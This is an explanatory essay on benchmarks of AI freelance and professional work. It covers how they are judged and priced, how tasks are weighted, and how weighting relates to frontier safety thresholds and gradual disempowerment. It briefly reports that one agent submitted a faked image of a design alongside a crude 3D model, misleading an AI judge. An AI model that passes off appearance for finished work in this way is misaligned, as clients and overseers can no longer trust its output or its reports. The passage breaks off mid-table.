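Three judges assess each piece of work independently, and the majority decides. They read the brief, open the professional's files and the agent's files, and ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. They have up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

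The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but judges can easily agree about very bad work. Agents failed at least 97% of the projects, often by submitting corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve. Two further checks are better evidence of the judges' reliability. The researchers reviewed every success themselves, and two of them re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no good work that the judges had rejected.

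### What the index leaves out

The excluded categories are a large part of freelance work. Some are impractical to test, such as local photography, which requires someone to be there, and search-engine optimization, which takes weeks to show results. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as coaching, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. It excludes desktop and mobile app development because judges need to see the result in a web browser, and most legal categories because the files contain personal information.

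These exclusions probably raise the score on balance, because agents on this benchmark never have to find out what a client wants or coordinate with colleagues. Even within the included categories, the researchers asked freelancers for any missing details, so agents get a complete brief, which a real client's first message often isn't.

Excluding writing has the opposite effect. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, which would have "provide[d] little information". This makes sense for a test meant to distinguish between agents, but it lowers the automation rate as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do. Suppose writing made up 10% of the work and agents could do 80% of the writing. Including it would raise a rate of 2.5% to about 10%, and a rate of 15.8% to about 22%.

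### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In the first results, from October 2025, the agent Manus led by completing six of 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, completing 15.8% of the 240 projects, or about 38. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports rates for two other newer models, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable's first published rate was 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the researchers had evaluated Fable on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

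The researchers also gave the newer models much better working conditions:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Agent software | OpenHands, Scale AI's own software, or a ready-made agent such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with an added tool for using graphical programs |
| Time per project | One hour by default for Scale AI's software | Up to 24 hours |
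| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Checking | No separate reviewer | A second agent criticizes the work, and the first revises it |

The newer agents also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound, and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one.

The earlier agents spent an average of only $2.34 per project and stopped because they considered the work finished, so a higher spending limit alone would probably not have helped them much. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. The second agent addresses this by opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back for revisions, which the extra money pays for.

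The update has no results for older models under the new conditions, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise came from better models. The new software can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 also ran in Claude Code with a critic and completed about half as many projects as Fable 5. But Fable 5 had three times the spending limit, which the researchers raised because the model costs more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for) and they wanted most projects to finish before reaching the limit.

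A client wants to know whether the whole system can deliver the work, and wouldn't care whether the model or the critic was responsible. But someone forecasting the next model's score from the scores of the last two would need to separate the model's contribution from the critic's.

The full leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Opus 4.6 fourth with 4.17%, Opus 4.5 fifth with 3.75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro last with 0.83%. The leaderboard gives no margins of error. If the projects are treated as a random sample, the margin on Fable's 15.8% is about plus or minus 4.6 points, so the improvement over 2.5% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects, which could easily be chance. The top entries date from July, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents would probably score higher.

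Results arrive slowly because people have to judge them. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, with its threshold set to match the human judges on earlier models. On newer models, its scores were much too high: it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, while the 3D model it submitted was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how much work they can do.

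### Prices that no client paid

Collecting real jobs and judging them by hand is expensive, so designers are tempted to estimate the prices and simplify the work. In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, Noever and McKee (2025) did both. They turned about 9,000 data-analysis postings from Freelancer.com, a marketplace similar to Upwork, into 1,115 small tasks that a computer could grade.

Noever and McKee trained a statistical model to predict the midpoint of each client's advertised price range from the posting's skill tags, such as "excel" or "machine learning". The model used the five most important tags, and its predictions accounted for about 65% of the variation in price. They then used the predictions, with some adjustments, as the tasks' prices.

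Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 78.7% of the tasks on this benchmark and "earned" $1.52 million of the roughly $1.6 million available. GPT-4o-mini earned $1.49 million, and Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, earned $702,000. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, had solved only 26.2% of the coding tasks in SWE-Lancer.

The difference arises mainly because the price stayed the same when the work changed. One client wanted a machine-learning method that trains on many devices at once, built into a phone app. Noever and McKee reduced jobs like this to their core, such as a single algorithm with a few test cases. The predicted price still reflects what clients offer for the whole job, including the app, so an agent that solves the small exercise gets credit for the full project.

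Predicting prices from tags also removes the differences between individual jobs that make payouts useful. Two jobs both tagged "python" and "web scraping" get the same predicted price, even if one takes an hour and the other a month. Such differences are part of the 35% of variation that the tags don't explain. The predicted price is closer to an average for a type of work, which wage data also provide.

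The dollar totals are wrong in any case. Noever and McKee give an average price of $306, and 1,115 tasks at that price would be worth about $341,000. Haiku's reported earnings are more than four times as much. Dividing them by the 877 tasks it solved gives an average of $1,735, a figure that also appears in the paper. The two averages can't both describe the same set of prices, so the earnings can't be used as dollar amounts. The success rates don't depend on the prices, and they show that small models could solve well-specified programming exercises. Noever and McKee caution that the results probably overstate how well agents would do as freelancers.

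Benchmarks don't always separate real prices from estimated ones. The Remote Labor Index mixes actual payments with freelancers' own estimates, and SWE-Lancer attaches real payments to tasks where the agent only chooses between proposals, which isn't what the client paid for. The case for weighting by payouts is strongest for SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, where the agent has to do the job the client paid for.

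### Freelance work as a sample of employment

Even perfect price data would describe only what clients buy from freelancers. The Center for AI Safety makes a broader claim in its newsletter *AISN #76*, which describes the projects in the Remote Labor Index as "designed to be representative of real remote work across the economy".

Freelancing is common, at least by the industry's own figures. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled knowledge workers in the United States and reported that 38% freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. Upwork profits from freelancing, so a neutral source would be better. Even by these figures, most skilled knowledge workers don't freelance, and some who do will find clients outside platforms like Upwork.

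The more serious problem is that employers and clients buy different things. A client can hire a stranger for a logo because the job is easy to describe and has a clear end. Employers tend to keep people for work that is hard to describe in advance or depends on knowing the company. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark. They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI can automate whole professions.

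One could try to correct for this by matching the projects to O*NET's occupations and weighting them by wages, but Mazeika and colleagues rejected O*NET for two reasons. First, its lists of work activities include entries such as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which apply to almost every project and so don't help show what a benchmark covers. Second, its occupations describe the continuing responsibilities of a long-term job, whereas a freelance project ends with a delivery. Upwork's categories instead separate kinds of project, such as 3D modelling and video animation.

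These are good reasons for using Upwork's categories to describe freelance projects, but they also count against treating the projects as a sample of employment. If O*NET's occupations fit the projects badly because employees do a different kind of work, an agent's success on the projects is weak evidence that it can do employees' work. Management and business operations account for about 24% of wages in the official statistics. The index includes some management consulting and market research but excludes project management and recruiting.

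The index also isn't a proportional sample of Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues describe it as much closer to real freelance work than earlier benchmarks, based on completion time and the mix of work. The average completion time of its projects, 28.9 hours, matches that of a sample of 275 Upwork jobs by 60 freelancers. To compare the mix of work, they asked a language model to sort the names of Upwork's categories into software, research and writing, or other, and compared the result with their projects. This method gives every category equal weight, however many jobs it contains, and they note that actual jobs are more skewed towards software. The index therefore resembles Upwork's list of categories more than the work clients buy there.

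Using freelancers' past projects adds another bias. Freelancers sold the researchers work they had the right to share, for an average of $41, so confidential work is probably missing. Projects that went badly are probably missing too, because every project needed a finished result good enough to serve as the standard.

A defender can reply that no benchmark covers everything, and that freelance projects test complete jobs. The Remote Labor Index covers less of the economy than GDPval but sets a stricter standard for completion. In October 2025, agents that came close to matching professionals on GDPval completed almost none of its freelance projects. An employer who had seen only the GDPval results could easily have overestimated how much work agents could finish without help.

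### A market that AI is changing

Another problem with freelance prices is that clients can stop posting a job as soon as AI can do it. Official wage data show such changes more slowly because they are three-year averages. On an earnings call about early 2026, Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also cites figures from the data company Vollna showing that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. At least half of the priced projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, so they are in the shrinking part of the market.

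Prices are also changing in other ways. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on two UCLA researchers' study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and client ratings became weaker predictors. So the same logo may have a different price in 2026 than in 2021, even though the work is no easier for an agent. Most Remote Labor Index projects with known dates are from the past five years, and the index doesn't adjust their costs for inflation.

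New kinds of work are growing at the same time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same category and month, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. In a payout-weighted benchmark, AI-related projects would count for more mainly because they are bigger.

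Updating the projects regularly would keep the prices current, but it would also make progress harder to see. Once agents could do most small translation jobs, clients would stop buying them, and the next edition would contain fewer. The score could then stay low for years while AI took over more of freelancers' work. A fixed set of projects avoids this, but its prices and mix of work become less like the current market every year. Designers could publish one score for the original projects and another for a fresh sample.

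## The case for counting every task equally

The headline score of the Remote Labor Index isn't weighted by price, so the $22,500 project counts as much as a $200 one. Scale Labs lists "dollars earned" among the benchmark's metrics but ranks agents only by automation rate. The Center for AI Safety didn't report dollars earned when it published Claude Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8%.

An unweighted rate is easy to explain. Fable 5 completed about 38 of 240 projects, or 15.8%, and readers don't need price data to understand that figure. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises designers to consider whether they can communicate their weights to their audience. A dollar-weighted score would depend on prices that outsiders can't check, because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

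Equal weights also prevent a few expensive tasks from determining the score. The $22,500 project accounts for 15.6% of all the money in the Remote Labor Index. An agent that completed that project and failed the other 239 would have an automation rate of 0.4% but a dollar-weighted score of 15.6%, which is close to Fable 5's automation rate.

Finally, equal weights suit people who want to know how many kinds of work an agent can do. Current agents can't transcribe music, according to the Center for AI Safety. If they learn to, they will be able to do one more kind of work, however little musicians charge for it.

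### The first results, weighted both ways

Mazeika and colleagues list dollars earned in an appendix, so the October 2025 agents can be scored both by dollars and by counting every project equally. The project counts in this table are each agent's automation rate multiplied by 240, the total number of projects.

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
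|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the money is less than half its share of the projects. Ranking the agents by earnings also changes their order. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 complete the same number of projects, but Sonnet earns about 50% more, and GPT-5 earns more than Grok despite completing one project fewer.

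Each agent completed only two to six projects, so these differences are weak evidence about which agent is better. One more success at the benchmark's average price of $633 would have put Grok ahead of both GPT-5 and Sonnet. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with a different set of tools that let it operate graphical programs. With these tools, it completed only two projects but earned $858, the same amount Grok earned from five. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

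The table is weak evidence that agents could do only cheap work. Manus's six projects were worth $287 on average, more than the median project's $200. A few large projects account for much of the money, so most random sets of six would miss those and earn less than 2.5% of the total. All six agents earned a smaller share of the money than of the projects, which is somewhat stronger evidence, although they may have succeeded at some of the same cheap projects.

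### How many tasks a weighted score is worth

Statisticians measure the loss of precision from unequal weights with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give a score as precise as the weighted one. Write v for a task's dollar value and x for the agent's result on it:

```
weighted score         =  (v₁ × x₁ + … + vₙ × xₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)
effective sample size  =  (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)
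                       =  n / (1 + CV²)
where CV = standard deviation of the values / their mean
```

CV is the coefficient of variation, which measures how unequal the values are. The derivation assumes that the results are independent and have the same variance, s². An equally weighted score from m tasks then has variance s²/m. The weighted score has variance s² × (v₁² + … + vₙ²) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)². Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the second line above.

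If four tasks are worth $100 each, the effective sample size is four. If one is worth $700 instead, the effective sample size falls to 1.9, so the weighted score from all four tasks is about as precise as an unweighted score from two.

GDPval shows how large the loss can be with real tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it would take a professional by the occupation's median hourly wage. They publish the mean and standard deviation of these values, which are enough to apply the formula. The margins of error below are for an agent that succeeds at half the tasks, with one pass-or-fail result per task.

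| | Public set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 1,320 |
| Mean value | $398 | $391 |
| Standard deviation | $599 | $1,297 |
| Effective sample size with dollar weights | about 67 | about 110 |
| Margin of error, equal weights | ±6.6 points | ±2.7 points |
| Margin of error, dollar weights | ±11.9 points | ±9.3 points |

The full set of 1,320 tasks would give a less precise score with dollar weights than the 220 public tasks give with equal weights. Under dollar weighting, the 1,100 additional tasks that professionals wrote and reviewed for the full set would raise the effective sample size by only 43.

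A single task causes much of the loss. The most valuable task in the full set is worth $32,028.70, which is exactly $52.94 an hour for 605 hours, also the longest completion time in the set. This task would get 6.2% of the weight, about 80 times its equal share. Removing it would raise the effective sample size from 110 to about 168. Its weight depends mostly on an estimate of how long the work takes. If the professionals had estimated 300 hours, the task would count for about half as much.

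Grading errors also matter more when tasks are weighted by dollar value. GDPval's human graders agree with each other about 71% of the time. In the public set, the most valuable task would carry 4.7% of a dollar-weighted score, so a different grade on that task could move an agent past several competitors.

Mazeika and colleagues don't give a standard deviation for prices in the Remote Labor Index, but the loss there must be even greater. The $22,500 project alone keeps the effective sample size below about 37, even if the other projects all have the same price. The researchers describe the prices as roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. For that distribution, 1 + CV² equals the square of the ratio of the mean to the median, which here is about 10. The roughly 228 projects with known prices would then have an effective sample size of about 23.

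An investor who wants to know what share of spending agents could compete for needs a dollar-weighted success rate. But when a benchmark has few tasks, the equally weighted score can be the better estimate even of that rate. For an agent that succeeds at about half of the 220 public GDPval tasks, the typical random error, or standard error, is 6.1 points with dollar weights and 3.4 with equal weights. Equal weights add a systematic error if the agent does better or worse on valuable tasks, but the equally weighted score has the smaller average squared error unless that systematic error exceeds about 5 points.

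Designers who want a dollar-weighted score can avoid most of the loss by drawing tasks in proportion to their value and taking a plain average. Valuable work then gets its full weight from many tasks instead of one. The drawback is that long tasks are expensive to write and grade.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Giving every domain the same weight doesn't give each the same influence on the ranking. Researchers have studied this problem in composite indicators, such as university rankings, which combine several measures into one score. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, weighting each at one third.

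Suppose the three measures are unrelated, but staff differ much more in publications (a variance of 7) than in teaching or administration (a variance of 1 each). Publications then explain 78% of the variation in the overall ratings, and teaching and administration explain 11% each. (The paper puts the last two at 1.6%, apparently a slip, since the shares of unrelated measures must add up to 100%.) The dean meant to value all three equally but has in effect ranked people by their publications.

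Putting the measures on a common scale solves only part of the problem. If all three have the same variance, but people who teach well also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7, the overall rating depends mostly on those two. Teaching and administration each explain 66% of the variation in the rating, while publications explain only 23%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

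Paruolo and colleagues found similar mismatches between weight and influence in published rankings. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10% and the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20%. They estimated that holding the recruiters' scores fixed would remove 54% of the variation in universities' totals, while holding the teacher ratio fixed would remove 20%.

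The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose three agents score 30, 50 and 70 on design and 52, 50 and 48 on bookkeeping. With equal weights their totals are 41, 50 and 59, so the ranking is the same as for design alone, and bookkeeping has little effect. A domain where every agent fails has no influence on the ranking. The six agents in the first Remote Labor Index results had 25 successes between them, so at most 25 of the 240 projects distinguished between the agents.

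Dollar weights have this problem too. It affects comparisons between agents. For a single agent, the weight still determines how much a ten-point gain in one domain adds to the total. But leaderboard readers mostly compare agents, and they may assume that equal weights mean every kind of work contributed equally to the ranking.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, describes the risk of double counting, where two measures capture the same thing and that thing gets both of their weights. An agent that writes good code may do well in related domains such as dashboards, web games and data analysis, which would give coding ability a large share of an equally weighted score even if nobody chose that.

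Reducing the weight of related domains isn't always right, however. The handbook gives the example of two e-business statistics, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but they arguably measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, dashboards and web games both require code, but clients buy them for different purposes. Someone counting kinds of work should keep both, while someone measuring underlying abilities might combine them.

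An average is also an imperfect measure of breadth, because a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. An agent that scores 90 on design and 10 on bookkeeping has the same average as one that scores 50 on both. The handbook recommends geometric averages for designers who want to limit this effect. The geometric average of two scores is the square root of their product, which is 30 for the first agent and 50 for the second. To measure how many kinds of work an agent can do, it may be simpler to count the domains in which it completes, say, at least half the projects.

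### How finely to divide the work

The most serious objection to equal weighting is that its results depend on how designers divide work into tasks and occupations. The European Commission handbook points out that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'" and can hide a lack of evidence for the weights.

In the three-occupation economy used earlier to compare the schemes, the agent succeeds at 60% of the work in occupation A, 10% in B and 30% in C. Suppose the statistical office splits one occupation in half, and the agent does equally well in both halves.

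| | Equal weights | Wage-bill weights | Employment weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 33.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| A split in two | 40.0% | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| B split in two | 27.5% | 24.8% | 18.7% |

The equally weighted score ranges from 27.5% to 40%, even though the agent and the work are the same. If the office kept dividing A into smaller pieces, the score would approach 60%. The wage-bill and employment scores don't change, because the two halves of an occupation together have the same total pay and number of workers as the whole.

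Official classifications contain many such splits. GDPval treats buyers and purchasing agents as one of its 44 occupations, but O*NET divides them into three: buyers of farm products, wholesale and retail buyers, and other purchasing agents. If GDPval had counted these three separately, buying would make up 6.5% of the score instead of 2.3%. Clinical laboratory workers, who aren't in GDPval, share one code in the wage data but have six in O*NET.

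Using wages to choose the occupations still makes the benchmark depend on how jobs are grouped. Buyers qualified for GDPval as a single occupation with combined pay of $39.8 billion. If they had been split into three occupations, each would have averaged about $13 billion, far below the $31.6 billion earned by mechanical engineers, the lowest-ranked of the five occupations chosen in manufacturing. At least one of the three, and possibly all of them, would not have been chosen.

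There is also more than one reasonable way to weight freelance categories equally, and the results differ. Upwork has 12 major categories, divided into 64 smaller ones. Web, mobile and software development contains 12 of the smaller categories and translation contains two. If each of the 64 counts equally, software gets 18.8% of the weight and translation 3.1%. If each of the 12 counts equally, both get 8.3%.

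Mazeika and colleagues ran into this problem when they charted their projects. They separated music composition from the rest of audio production because the work is so different, and they note that most of Upwork's categories could be split the same way. In a score that gave each of the benchmark's 23 categories equal weight, this split would raise the combined share of music and audio from 4.3% to 8.3%. The automation rate wouldn't change, because it is calculated by counting projects, regardless of category.

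But a count of projects depends on how clients divide their work. The bathroom project asks for three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a digital copy of the floor plan. Another client might have commissioned these as three separate jobs, and the same work would then count three times. An agent that could only draw the floor plan would fail the combined project but succeed at one of the three separate jobs. Payout weights would keep the total weight the same if the three prices added up to the original one, but the agent would still get credit for the floor plan only if it were a separate job.

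Benchmark designers who adopt somebody else's categories before testing any agents will find it harder to choose divisions that favour a particular model. But this doesn't make the categories equally important, because the people who drew them up had other purposes in mind.

### Several scores, with margins of error

Since each scheme measures something different, designers could report results under more than one. The OECD and Commission handbook recommends recalculating an index with different weights and showing how much the rankings change. Readers could then see whether an agent leads by projects, by categories and by dollars, or by only one of these, in which case they should know which.

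Without margins of error, though, readers may mistake noise for an effect of the weights. When every project counts equally, a 95% interval for Manus's first result runs from about 1.2% to 5.3%, and Gemini's runs from 0.2% to 3.0%. These intervals overlap even though Manus came first and Gemini last, so GPT-5's overtaking Grok under dollar weights could easily be chance.

Some benchmarks already publish margins of error. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test agents on professional work, list Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 on tasks from banking, law and consulting, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9. These margins show that the order of the top two is uncertain. Designers should also report a margin for the difference between two agents' scores. Both agents attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and separate margins can make the difference look less certain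 than it is.

Calculating these margins would take little extra work for the Remote Labor Index. Its designers already draw 100 random samples of projects, allowing repeats, and recalculate their Elo ratings for each sample to see how much the ratings vary. They could do the same for the automation rate and dollars earned. They could also publish a table with each project's category, price and results, which would let readers apply their own weights without seeing the private briefs.

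The missing dollar figure matters most for Fable 5. It earned about 7.6% of the money if its roughly 38 projects had the same average price as Manus's six, and about 16% if their prices were typical of the whole benchmark. With an effective sample size of 23, a dollar-weighted score of 16% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, compared with 4.6 points for the automation rate.

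## Two views of which weights would measure risk

Nobody designed the weights discussed so far to measure the risk of catastrophe. Choosing weights that track the risk of losing control of AI requires a theory of how that would happen, and there are two very different ones. In the first, catastrophe comes through a handful of dangerous abilities that few people are paid to use, so wage weights would be almost useless. In the second, AI gradually takes over ordinary paid work and people lose influence because nobody needs their labour, so wage weights would be fairly close to ideal.

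### Thresholds for a few capabilities

AI developers mostly work from the first theory. Several publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities they test for and the precautions they plan to take if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

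| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
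| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, but in September OpenAI still used the same definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

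Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated in July, has a similar list. It separates known chemical and biological weapons from new ones, and it includes AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic would consider another threshold, for automated research, met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the pace of progress, or if Anthropic expected this to happen.

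Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets separate thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for different dangers. The lists of dangers vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risk categories.

Under these thresholds, a low result in one category can't make up for a high one in another, as it could in an average. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Because of that category alone, the company tightened its security controls and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the tighter controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

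OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating a month later. In one test, Astra had to break into a widely used web browser without expert guidance. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The tested version lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

Astra was much weaker at some biology. It beat a simple, freely available program on only 11.3% of DNA-design tasks, and OpenAI had set the warning level for that test at 90%. Given four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% of a set of reverse-engineering challenges, which involve working out how a program functions without its source code. Averaging the two results gives 55%, which makes Astra look like a middling model and hides the reason OpenAI restricted it.

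The rule in the frameworks is closer to a maximum. Write s for the model's result in a category and t for the threshold there:

```
raise the alarm if  s₁ ≥ t₁  or  s₂ ≥ t₂  or … or  sₖ ≥ tₖ
which is the same as  max(s₁/t₁, s₂/t₂, …, sₖ/tₖ) ≥ 1
```

This formula has no weights. Designers only decide which capabilities to list and where to set each threshold, but both decisions involve a lot of judgement. For one biology test, OpenAI set a preliminary threshold using a statistical baseline, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anyone can recalculate a wage weight from public tables, but outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's judgement about a threshold.

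### How much AI research counts in a wage-weighted score

OpenAI and Anthropic treat the automation of AI research as a major danger. Employment statistics don't list "AI researcher" as an occupation, but computer and information research scientists are a reasonable starting point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 37,200 of them in May 2025, and their mean pay was $153,930.

```
employment share:  37,200 / 155,495,730                            =  0.024%
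wage-bill share:   (37,200 × $153,930) / (155,495,730 × $69,770)   =  0.053%
```

If an agent went from failing every task in this occupation to completing them all, and its other results stayed the same, its wage-weighted score would rise by 0.053 points and its employment-weighted score by 0.024. Improving by 1.2 points on the work of general and operations managers would raise the wage-weighted score by the same amount. Automating all fast food and counter work would raise the wage-weighted score about 22 times as much.

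A change of 0.053 points would be too small to detect, because with dollar weights the full GDPval set would have a margin of error of about 9 points, more than 170 times as large. But if the change meant that AI research was fully automated, OpenAI would have to halt further development under its own framework until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Equal weights don't help much. With about 830 occupations in the tables, automating this occupation would add 0.12 points. GDPval doesn't include it.

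The occupation is an imperfect stand-in for AI research. It is too broad, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes its members as people who "design innovative uses for new and existing computing technology", which includes much research unrelated to AI. The occupation also leaves out many people who build AI systems. Anthropic's threshold refers to research engineers as well as scientists, and employers probably report many of these engineers as software developers or data scientists.

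The pay figures also miss many bonuses, which may be large at AI companies, and all researchers in places such as London or Beijing.

As an upper limit, adding every software developer and data scientist in the country would raise the wage-bill share from 0.053% to about 2.7%. The true share must be far lower, because nearly all of these people do work other than AI research. Even if AI researchers' total wages were ten times the official figure for computer research scientists, automating their work would move the score by only about half a point.

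A defender of wage weights could reply that automated AI research would soon produce agents that were better at accounting, law and everything else, so the wage-weighted score would rise quickly. Anthropic gives a similar reason for concentrating on AI research, which could speed up progress so much that the other dangers on its list also arrive quickly. But the score would rise only after research had accelerated, so the warning would come late, and the first theory is mainly about having enough time to prepare.

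### When losing paid work is the danger

Some dangers would be hard to include on a list like OpenAI's. OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that capability tests can closely track the potential harm. If people lost influence through millions of separate decisions to use AI instead of hiring someone, there might be no particular ability to test.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of decline could be an existential catastrophe. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people reasonably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function.

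Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because someone pays them, and the customer can afford it because someone pays the customer for other work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns or controls the AI. Former workers have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what those workers want. Strikes also lose their force when an employer can replace the strikers with software.

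Governments have similarly needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would have less reason to give citizens a say.

Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, making it harder for people to pass laws that protect their economic position. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

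In this way, people as a whole could lose control of what happens to them even if no AI system seeks power and every system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

They describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but have little influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

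If this argument is right, wage-bill weights come close to measuring the danger directly. An agent that can do work worth 25% of all wages threatens about a quarter of the income that people earn by being useful to employers. On this view, computer research scientists should have a tiny weight, because their pay supports very little of the population's influence.

Employment weights fit the political half of the argument better. Each worker has one vote, whatever their salary, and a general strike depends on how many people join. Neither scheme gives enough weight to the jobs a government needs to stay in power. The official tables exclude the military, so automating an entire army would leave both scores unchanged. Police patrol officers in the public sector make up only 0.4% of employment, but a government that could replace them would depend much less on public cooperation.

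### Measuring labour's share directly

Benchmarks can only show which paid work agents could take over. Anyone who thinks influence comes from being paid can instead look at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% of US GDP for more than a century.

The level depends on whose earnings count. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, but that figure leaves out what the self-employed earn.

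The labour share can detect changes that a wage-weighted benchmark misses. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which $60 goes to workers. It could change in two ways:

| | Total income | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $60 | 60% |
| AI takes over a quarter of paid work, and the workers find no other jobs | $100 | $45 | 45% |
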